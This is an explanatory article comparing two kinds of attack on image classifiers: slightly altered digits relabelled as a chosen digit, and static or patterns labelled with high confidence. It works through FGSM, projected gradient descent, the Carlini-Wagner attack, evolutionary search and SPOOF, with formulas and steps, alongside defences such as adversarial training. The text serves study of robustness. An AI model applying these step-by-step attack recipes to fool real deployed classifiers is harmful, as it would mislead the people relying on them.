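# Trivial and non-trivial fooling inputs: altered digits and non-digits classified as a chosen digit

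## What a digit classifier computes, and two ways to fool it

An image classifier is a program that assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A fooling input is a picture that the classifier labels, with high confidence, as something no person would see in it. An attacker can fool a classifier of handwritten digits in two ways. The attacker can take a real digit, say a 4, and alter it slightly until the classifier outputs 9 while people still read it as a 4. The attacker can also produce a picture that isn't a digit, such as a patch of static, that the classifier labels as a 7 with high confidence. The first is informally called trivial and the second non-trivial, because the second supposedly takes more work and reveals more. Whether that is right depends on what the classifier computes and on what counts as success for each attack.

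### From pixels to a label

Most of the experiments on digits use MNIST, which LeCun, Bottou and colleagues built from two sets of handwritten digits from NIST, the US standards agency, and described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). Census Bureau employees had written one set and high-school students the other. NIST had meant the first for training and the second for testing, but the employees' digits were much cleaner, so LeCun and colleagues mixed the two. They scaled each black-and-white digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, which added some grey along the edges of the strokes, and centred it in a 28-by-28-pixel image. They trained on 60,000 of these images and tested on 10,000 others.

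A classifier receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. Few of the numbers lie in between. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the images as essentially binary, with each pixel either "ink" or "no ink".

Suppose the image is a 7. The simplest classifier that LeCun and colleagues tried multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It does this ten times, once per digit, with a different set of weights each time, which makes 7,850 adjustable numbers in all. The digit with the highest sum is the answer. This linear classifier got 12% of the test images wrong. LeNet-5, their convolutional network, first passes small learned filters over the image and combines the results through several layers, and its error rate was 0.95%. (The original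 LeNet-5 ended by measuring distances to ten templates. Later versions end in ten sums, as the linear classifier does.)

The ten final sums are the logits, written $z_0$ to $z_9$. They can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}}$$

If the logit is 9 for the digit 7, 4 for the digit 9 and 0 for each of the other eight digits, the exponentials are about 8,103 for the 7, 55 for the 9 and 1 for each of the others. Dividing each exponential by their total gives the digit 7 a probability of 99.2% and the digit 9 a probability of 0.7%. The classifier outputs the label 7 with 99.2% confidence.

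The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 100 from all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Confidence therefore measures how far one class leads the others, and a class can lead by a wide margin on an image that fits none of them. If the other nine logits are equal, a lead of about 11.4 is enough for 99.99% confidence. The ten probabilities also always add up to one, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". The closest it can come is 10% for each class. According to *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), people would report this even spread for an unrecognisable image, but a standard softmax can put high confidence on one class even when every class fits badly.

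### Which pixels raise a chosen score

Training adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The tutorial *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, which uses a large collection of photographs, describes the attacker as asking how a slight change to a pixel affects the score of the class they want.

The gradient of the logit $z_t$ with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x z_t$, holds one number for each of the 784 pixels. A positive number means that adding a little ink at that pixel raises the score for class $t$, a negative number means that removing a little ink raises it, and the size of the number gives the rate. In the linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights for $t$, which is the same for every image. In a deeper network, the gradient changes from image to image, and backpropagation,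 which is also used in training, computes it in one backward pass through the layers.

Raising a logit is only half the job, since the rivals may rise with it. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability takes this into account:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j} p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

The second term is the average of all ten classes' gradients, weighted by their current probabilities. An attacker trying to turn a 4 into a 9 needs pixels that affect the scores for 4 and 9 differently, because a pixel that raises both scores equally helps little.

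These pixels need not form the shape of the target digit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s and displayed the signs of its weights as a picture, which shows the most effective direction in which to change any image. They remark that a human observer would not readily see a connection between this picture and 3s or 7s. The most efficient way to raise the score for 7 may therefore look nothing like drawing a 7, and both attacks rely on this.

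### When each attack succeeds

Both attacks must produce an image $x'$, with every pixel between 0 and 1, that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class $t$ with confidence $p_t(x') \geq \tau$. Experiments set the required confidence $\tau$ at different values. Schott and colleagues required 0.9, while *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reported images classified with 99.99% confidence. Much work on altered digits counts any wrong label as a success, whatever the confidence, so a fair comparison must use the same $\tau$ for both attacks.

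What remains concerns the starting point and the human reader:

- In the in-domain attack there is a starting image $x$ that people read as some other digit $s$. The result must stay within a perturbation budget, $\lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon$ for a stated distance, and a person must still read $s$.
- In the out-of-domain attack a person must read no digit in $x'$. There need be no starting image and no budget.

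The first definition uses a budget because an algorithm cannot ask a person at every step whether the digit is still readable. Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.25, arguing that people can easily read the resulting images. If the budget is too large, an altered image can stay within it and still be unreadable. At 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey square, from which no classifier could recover the original digit.

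For this reason it is safer to sort cases by what a person sees in the result. The table takes 9 as the target.

| Starting input | Person sees the original digit | Person sees the target digit | Person sees no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid 4 | In-domain attack, if within the budget | The 4 has become a 9 and the label is correct | Out-of-domain attack that happened to start from a digit |
| Noise, a blank field, a logo | Impossible, as there was no digit | Someone has drawn a 9 and the label is correct | Out-of-domain attack |

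The middle column is the trivial case. If an attacker closes the top of an open 4, it becomes a 9, and both the classifier and a person would call it a 9. The change meets the numerical condition but fools nobody. Schott and colleagues treat this outcome as the mark of a good classifier. They would consider MNIST solved once a model reached 99% accuracy and the altered digits that changed its answer began to look to people, too, as if they could belong to either class.

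The boundaries between the columns are not always clear. LeNet-5 misread 82 test images, and LeCun and colleagues judged some of them genuinely ambiguous, so people can disagree even about what the original digit is. It can also be unclear whether an image shows a digit at all. When they split handwritten strings into single characters, LeCun and colleagues had to ask whether the right half of a cut 4 was a 1 or a "noncharacter". Static and logos are clearly not digits, which is one reason to prefer them as test cases.

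### The names in use

Interest in altered images grew out of a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and others, which introduced the term "adversarial example". Goodfellow and colleagues used the term for inputs made by small, deliberately worst-case changes to real data. Other writers use it for any input built to mislead a model, and *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) says there is no precise definition of when an example qualifies.

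The second kind has more names. Nguyen and colleagues introduced "fooling images" for pictures that people cannot recognise but a network labels with near certainty. The idea of a class for junk is older. Bromley and Denker (1993) used the word "rubbish" in their title, *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, and LeCun and colleagues allowed for a background "rubbish" class in one of their training criteria. Goodfellow and colleagues used "rubbish class examples" for degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the trained categories, and noted that "fooling images" had revived an old concept. Schott and colleagues wrote of "distal adversarials", images that resemble nothing in the training set and typically look like noise. "Non-example" is a looser term with no clear originator in this literature.

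The terms are used inconsistently. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* uses "fooling image", the name for the second kind of attack, for an example of the first kind, a photograph of a banana altered slightly to move it towards another class. Goodfellow separates the two most clearly in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, where he defines the first as a slightly modified real example and the second as an input that the classifier assigns to a class even though it belongs to none. Zhou and Firestone (2018) also show the two as separate items in a study of how people interpret such images.

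None of these writers uses "trivial" and "non-trivial" as names for the two attacks. The words are descriptions that imply a judgment about the attacks, unlike the neutral terms "in-domain attack" and "out-of-domain attack".

### Three meanings of "harder"

The claim that the out-of-domain attack is the more interesting of the two has some support, since interest is partly a matter of surprise and the result was unexpected. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a search for high confidence would produce recognisable pictures, but on digits it produced static and bars. The claim that this attack is also the harder one is less straightforward, because "harder" can mean several things, and an attack may be harder in one sense but not in another.

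The effort needed to fool a classifier can be measured in computation, as the number of gradients the attacker must compute or, if only the outputs are visible, the number of images the attacker must submit. Published figures set only an upper limit on this effort, because they describe a particular method and an easier one may exist. Nguyen and colleagues produced many of their images by evolutionary search, using many generations of random mutation. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that this was more than the task needed, except perhaps on ImageNet.

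It can also mean how many conditions an attack must meet and how tight they are. By that measure the out-of-domain attack looks easier, because it has no perturbation limit and may search the whole space of images. With a limit of 0.25 per pixel, the in-domain attacker must stay inside a box that occupies at most one part in $10^{236}$ of that space (each of 784 pixels can range over at most half its scale, and $0.5^{784} \approx 10^{-236}$). But volume alone doesn't determine which attack is easier, because that depends on the density of successful inputs in each region, and a small box around a real digit may be full of them.

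Goodfellow and colleagues call making a fooling image for a particular class "a harder problem" than making one for any class at all. For example, Goodfellow mentions a network that labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence, so random noise easily produces a horse label but is of little use to an attacker who wants a frog label. Both tasks are out-of-domain attacks, so the remark does not support the claim that such attacks are harder than altering a digit.

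The last meaning concerns the defender. An attack that takes almost no effort can still be very hard to stop. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, recalls that finding the failures of image classifiers was "essentially trivial", while the field had a very hard time producing defences that worked. He was speaking of images that had an original label, so the defender at least knows the right answer, since an altered 4 is still a 4. Goodfellow argues that refusing to process an altered image is better than mislabelling it but still unsatisfactory, because people can read the image and a classifier ought to as well. Static has no right answer among the ten digits, so refusal is the correct response, and the defender needs a classifier that can detect when to refuse.

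## Perturbing a valid digit toward another class

The in-domain attacker has a digit that the classifier reads correctly, say a 4, and wants the label 9. The attacker can measure how far an image $x'$ is from getting that label with the loss $L(x', t) = -\log p_t(x')$. The loss is 0 when the classifier gives the target class $t$ a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The attack is then an optimisation problem:

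$$\min_{x'} \; L(x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^{784}$$

The two conditions are the perturbation budget and the valid range of pixel values.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead set no budget and looked for the smallest change that produces the label $t$. This shows how much budget the attack needs, whereas a search with a fixed budget shows only whether the attack works at that budget. Neither search is exact for a neural network because its loss has many local minima, so a smaller successful change than the one an attacker finds may always exist.

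An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, is easier than a targeted one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as equivalent to running a targeted attack toward each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

### Measuring distance in pixels

Three distances are common. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ between the two images. $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. They can rank the same alterations in opposite orders:

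| Change to an MNIST image | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from blank to full ink | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine pixels go from blank to full ink | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

Inking nine pixels adds a short stroke, perhaps enough to close the top of a 4. This change is much smaller under $L_2$ than a faint haze over the whole image, but much larger under $L_\infty$. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 therefore allows the haze but not the stroke, which is roughly what an experimenter wants if the digit is to remain a 4. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of the three distances perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

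### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that uses the whole $L_\infty$ budget in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the original digit, keeps only the sign of each of its 784 entries, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, t)\right)$$

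Pixels with small gradients change as much as pixels with large ones, because the $L_\infty$ constraint limits each pixel's change separately.

A linear classifier with two classes shows why this is effective. Suppose the score for "9 rather than 4" is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant, and each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. If a particular 4 has a score of −10, two-class softmax converts this score to a probability of $1/(1+e^{10})$, or about 0.00005, that the image is a 9. The attacker adds 0.3 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.3 from each pixel with a negative one. Each change raises the score by only 0.015, but together they add $784 \times 0.015 = 11.76$. The score becomes +1.76, and the classifier outputs 9 with a confidence of about 0.85.

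Random changes of the same size barely move the score. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about $0.015 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.42$. To reach the boundary at zero, a random change would have to move the score about 24 times as far as it typically does. The chosen signs move the score $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times as far as random ones typically do, and this factor grows with the number of pixels. In general, if the weights have an average size of $m$ and the image has $n$ pixels, the attacker can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this product grows with the size of the image while the largest change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$.

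The calculation ignores clipping at black and white. Most MNIST pixels are already at 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction. If clipping blocked half of the helpful moves, the same budget would add only 5.88 and the classifier would still output 4. Real classifiers are still about as fragile as the example suggests. At a budget of 0.25, the method raised the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear 3-versus-7 classifier from 1.6% to 99%.

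For a deeper network the step only approximates the most damaging change, because the gradient changes along the way. It still worked on a network of "maxout" units, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly around a typical image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A typical network is made up of linear pieces, and the paper found that the path from a digit to its altered version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. But Carlini and Wagner measured the target's logit along such paths for their own attack and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. In that case, the worked example is a fair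 guide to the size of the effect, though not to exactly how a deep network produces it.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair for a gradient that changes along the way is to take smaller steps and recompute it after each one. Projected gradient descent does this, and after every step it returns the image to the permitted region:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k, t)\right)\right)$$

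Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each pixel separately. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a blank pixel can end anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and a fully inked one anywhere between 0.7 and 1.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard test. On MNIST they took 40 steps of size 0.01, starting from a random point within the budget rather than from the digit itself. Different starting points lead to different local optima of the loss, so the attacker can run the search many times and keep the best result. They tried 100,000 starts for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that the search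 could have missed an isolated, much better solution.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change. In its $L_2$ version their attack minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'), \; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term penalises distance. The second is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It falls as the target's logit rises relative to that largest logit, and stops falling once the target's logit is higher by $\kappa$. The search can then focus on making the change smaller.

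They had tried seven versions of the second term, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst. Versions that used probabilities could do badly because softmax is almost flat when one class is far ahead. For one of them, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original digit and $2^{-1}$ at the closest successful image, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. The gap between logits changes much more evenly.

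The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The attacker searches for the smallest value that changes the label, because a larger one alters the image more than necessary. To keep the pixels valid without clipping, the attacker writes each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and adjusts $w$.

The margin $\kappa$ controls confidence. With ten classes, a target logit 4.4 above every other logit guarantees 90% confidence. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to zero in their main experiments, so the distances they report are for inputs that only just reach the target class, and would be somewhat larger if high confidence were required.

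All this takes more computation. The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient, and Mądry and colleagues' basic attack needs 40. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image, although 1,000 steps usually gave nearly the same result. Even so, every attack they ran took at most a few minutes per image.

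### What the early experiments found on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six small non-convolutional classifiers: three linear ones, two networks with two hidden layers, and one built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. For each, they looked for the smallest changes that would reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero. The average root-mean-square change ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 per pixel, or an $L_2$ distance of about 1.6 to 3.9. The most fragile classifier was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which made no errors on the unaltered training images.

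They also added random noise for comparison. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the deliberate change for either of the two-layer networks, caused no errors in them. At 0.3, the error rates were still only about 5%. Images that fool the classifier are therefore close to the original digit but rare, so random noise seldom produces one, as the worked example would predict. Many of the altered digits also fooled classifiers other than the one used to make them, though the rate varied widely. The two-layer network with 200 units per layer misclassified only 6.6% of the images made against the one with 100, while one of the linear classifiers misclassified 28.9% of the same images.

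Carlini and Wagner worked with a convolutional network that was 99.5% accurate and attacked the first 1,000 test images. They recorded the average distance for the easiest wrong digit, for one chosen at random and for the hardest:

| Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
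| Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Repeated gradient sign steps, $L_\infty$ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Fast gradient sign, $L_\infty$ | 0.22 | 0.26 | none found |

Every attack except the fast gradient sign method reached its target every time. That method succeeded for only 42% of random targets and none of the hardest ones, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A single step is often enough to move a digit out of its correct class, but it does not reliably move it into a chosen wrong one. Repeating the step fixes most of the problem, and the more elaborate Carlini-Wagner search reduces the distance from the original digit only a little further.

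The changes are small by all three measures. Sixteen pixels are about 2% of the image. An $L_2$ distance of 1.76 is about the same as fully inking three blank pixels, but the change is spread over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner judged almost all the $L_2$ results visually indistinguishable from the originals. The main exception was a 7 altered to be classified as a 6.

### In what sense the attack is trivial

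The attacker starts with an image of a valid digit, which people will usually still read correctly if the changes are small. The attack only has to move the image across the boundary between two classes, which is close by in an undefended network. The gradient supplies the direction, so the attacker doesn't need a model of what digits look like or any idea of what distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

A large enough budget also guarantees success, because at an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 the attacker can replace the 4 with a real 9. Any image within one budget is also within every larger one, so a success rate means little without the distance. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however much the image had changed, so the small distances in their results matter more than the 100% success rate.

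### Small budgets and defended models

The argument that the attack is trivial is based on undefended models. If the attacker is limited to small changes and the defender has trained the model to withstand changes of that size, the attacker may find no image that fools it.

Fooling inputs can exist near a digit even when an attack fails to find them. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, which caused the gradients of the softmax output to be rounded to zero, and the earlier attacks relied on those gradients. Their own attack uses the logits instead and succeeded every time. For a random target, the average $L_2$ distance rose only from 1.76 on an undefended network to 2.2 on a distilled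 one.

Adversarial training has held up much better. Ordinary training chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss on the worst image within the budget around each one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The trainer takes a batch of digits, runs projected gradient descent to find altered versions that the current network misclassifies, and adjusts the weights so that the network gives those versions their original labels (4 for an altered 4, for example). For the next batch, the trainer runs a new attack on the updated network, so the network cannot rely on memorising a fixed set of altered images.

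The altered images used in training have to come from a real attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on digits with random noise, it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. Training on digits altered by that method reduced the error rate to 17.9%. But a network can learn to resist only the attack used in its training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with single gradient sign steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had an accuracy of 84.89% on unaltered images and 0.00% under a stronger attack with the same budget. Training with several steps makes this less likely, and the number can be small. The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with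 three steps.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, larger than the average distance that Carlini and Wagner had needed even for the hardest targets. Without adversarial training, their network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method. The adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits, 92.7% under a targeted version of projected gradient descent, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. The network also had to be large enough, because very small networks trained this way output the same digit for every image.

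These MNIST figures date from 2017, and the main comparisons now use photographs. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack, and usually measure it with AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a fixed set of four attacks: two variants of projected gradient descent (one of them targeted), a targeted search for the nearest boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Researchers still use the older attacks alongside it, for example in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

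*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust model on each of its four tracks comes from MeanSparse, a 2024 method, and the newest models listed are also from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported almost the same robust accuracy with a different kind of network, and higher accuracy on unaltered images.

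| Benchmark and budget | Bunzel's top model: unaltered / attacked | Wu and colleagues: unaltered / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 95.76% / 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 97.00% / 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 82.45% / 44.07% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80% / 62.12% | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, the top model mislabels about 25% of the attacked images, but it mislabels 6% without any attack, so AutoAttack changes the outcome for about 18%. These figures count any wrong label, so an attacker who needs one particular label would succeed less often. For most images the attack is far from trivial, at least with the methods in AutoAttack. A better attack could lower the model's accuracy further, as happened with one of the networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*,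 which kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

However, the defence needs a lot of training images. Wu and colleagues used up to 50 million artificial images. In a smaller test, replacing nine-tenths of the real images with generated ones raised robust accuracy from about 57% to 74%. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. According to Bunzel, the most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on them than the best undefended model.

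The protection also depends on the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it at budgets slightly above that. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 per pixel, a tenth as large, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it if people would overlook a larger change.

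## Constructing a non-digit that is classified as a chosen digit

The out-of-domain attacker has no original digit to preserve, so the optimisation problem has no perturbation budget:

$$\max_{x'} \; p_t(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in [0,1]^{784}$$

An attacker needs only one gradient to construct a non-digit that a linear classifier labels as the chosen digit. In the two-class example from the previous section, each weight is +0.05 or −0.05. If half the weights are positive and the constant is zero, an attacker who fully inks the 392 pixels with positive weights and leaves the others blank gets a score of $392 \times 0.05 = 19.6$, which softmax converts to a confidence above 99.9999%. If the positive weights are scattered over the image, the result looks like static. The best-known attack on deep networks needed many more steps and used no gradient.

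### Evolving static

Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that changes images at random and keeps the ones that score best. It stores the best image found so far for each class, so ten images for MNIST. It repeatedly picks one of these at random, mutates a copy and runs the classifier on the copy. If the copy gets a higher probability for any class than that class's stored image has, it replaces that image. A mutated copy of the image stored for "3" can therefore become the image stored for "8". The attacker needs only the output probabilities, so the method also works on a classifier whose weights are secret.

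The simpler version of Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm stores an image as a list of pixel values and starts from uniform random noise. Each mutation changes about a tenth of the values at first, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. They ran it against a version of LeNet with an error rate of 0.94%. Within 50 generations, every run had produced images that looked like static but that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

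On ImageNet the same method did much worse. The target was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each image had 196,608 values (three for each of 256 by 256 pixels). After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%.

### Evolving patterns

The other version evolves a small pattern-producing network that draws the image. The network takes the coordinates $(x, y)$ of a pixel and outputs its grey level or colour, and running it on every pixel gives the whole picture. Its units apply simple functions such as a sine or a Gaussian. A Gaussian of $x$ alone draws one vertical bar, and a sine of $y$ alone draws horizontal bands. Evolution changes the weights, functions and connections, and adds units over time, so the first pictures are simple and later ones can be more complex. A single mutation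 can move or recolour a whole shape, whereas mutating separate pixels only changes the noise.

Nguyen and colleagues chose this encoding because it can produce recognisable pictures. People had used it on the website Picbreeder to breed pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. AlexNet's labels for these pictures often matched the names people had given them.

When the classifier selected the images, the MNIST results were again unrecognisable, and they reached 99.99% confidence after only a few generations. However, images for the digit 1 tended to contain vertical bars, images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, and images for 3 and 8 often resembled each other. The search had found parts of digits that help distinguish one digit from the others, and these were enough for a confident classification without the rest of the digit.

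Patterns worked far better than static on AlexNet, reaching a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labels correctly is 86.7%, so a confidence threshold that rejected half of the patterns would also reject more than half of those photographs. Many of the patterns contain a feature of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. These features often repeat, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the confidence usually fell a little.

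Some of these images also fool networks not used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved images against one of each pair. On MNIST, the other network gave the same label to 46% of the images, and both networks were at least 99% confident on 27%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to only about a fifth of the images. An attacker can also search against several networks at once. When evolution used the average confidence of three ImageNet networks, it found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations.

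### Why static did badly on ImageNet

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that MNIST networks were easy to fool because they overfit a small training set, so they tested this on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images. The result for static seems to support their suspicion, but the result for patterns doesn't, because it showed that the same network, AlexNet, was easy to fool with a suitable search.

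The number of classes probably matters too. With both encodings, an image has to score higher for one class than for 999 others, some of them very similar. Patterns did worst on dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has more than a hundred kinds. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network may have overfit these animals less because it saw more training images of them overall, or an image that raises the score for one breed may also raise the scores for similar breeds, which keeps the softmax probability of each one low. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the animals with the most training images also have the most similar classes.

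Image size explains why static in particular did worse on ImageNet. Early in a run, one mutation changes about 78 values in an MNIST image but almost 20,000 in an ImageNet image. With so many changes at once, most of the helpful and harmful ones cancel, much as random noise barely changed the score in the linear example. This slows progress but doesn't stop it, so a longer search should help.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the 2014 experiments. With the original settings, about 8,000 queries (submitted images) per class, static reached a median confidence of 25.89% on AlexNet, close to the 2014 figure. With 50,000 queries per class and a larger population, it reached 99.91%. The poor result in 2014 was therefore mostly due to stopping too early. Patterns are still quicker on AlexNet, reaching 90.81% with 2,000 queries per class.

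### Following the gradient

If the attacker knows the weights, there is no need to guess which changes will help. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the target's probability:

$$x^{k+1} = x^k + \alpha \, \nabla_x p_t(x^k)$$

This method is close to the projected gradient descent of the in-domain attack, but it omits the step that returns the image to a small region around a real digit. The optimisation started from the average ImageNet image plus a very small amount of random noise and stopped at 99.99% confidence. The images shown are mostly unrecognisable, and different starting noise produces different final images for the same class.

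Earlier work used this method to visualise what a network had learned, adding a penalty to make the pictures clearer. Nguyen and colleagues also tried such additions. Shrinking the pixel values by 1% after every step made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With smaller gradient steps and a slight blur after each one, images for many classes never reached 99% confidence, though some were clearer still. On AlexNet, then, the method can produce pictures that resemble the target class, but not when an attacker maximises confidence alone.

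### Changing one pixel at a time

Gupta and colleagues also proposed a simpler attack of their own, SPOOF, which needs neither a gradient nor a population of images:

1. Start with a black image, in which every value is 0.
2. Pick a pixel at random, and one of its three colour channels.
3. Draw a new value for that channel at random between 0 and 1.
4. Submit the changed image to the classifier and read off the probability of the target class.
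5. Keep the change if the probability has risen, and undo it otherwise.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the query budget runs out.

The search never accepts a change that lowers the probability, so it could get stuck at an image that no single change improves, but this rarely prevented success. Gupta and colleagues attacked three unmodified ImageNet networks: AlexNet, the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of 16-by-16-pixel patches. They allowed up to 50,000 queries for each of the 1,000 classes.

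| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

On ViT-B/16, the attack worked for every class while leaving more than 96% of the image black. The other 3.62% is about 1,800 scattered pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The median confidence passed 95% after 13,700 queries. On the two convolutional networks, the attack failed for some classes, which is why their means are far below their medians.

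The share of classes fooled is a looser measure than the confidence. In one AlexNet rerun, Gupta and colleagues count 65.4% of classes as fooled although the median confidence was only 25.89%, so a class evidently counts as fooled once the target is the network's top choice, even at low confidence. If an attack had to reach 90% confidence to succeed, the shares for AlexNet and ResNet-50 would be lower than those in the table.

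Their reruns of the 2014 methods on the same networks allow a direct comparison of the median confidence:

| Method and queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Evolved patterns, 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Evolved static, 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Evolved static, 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
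| SPOOF, 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

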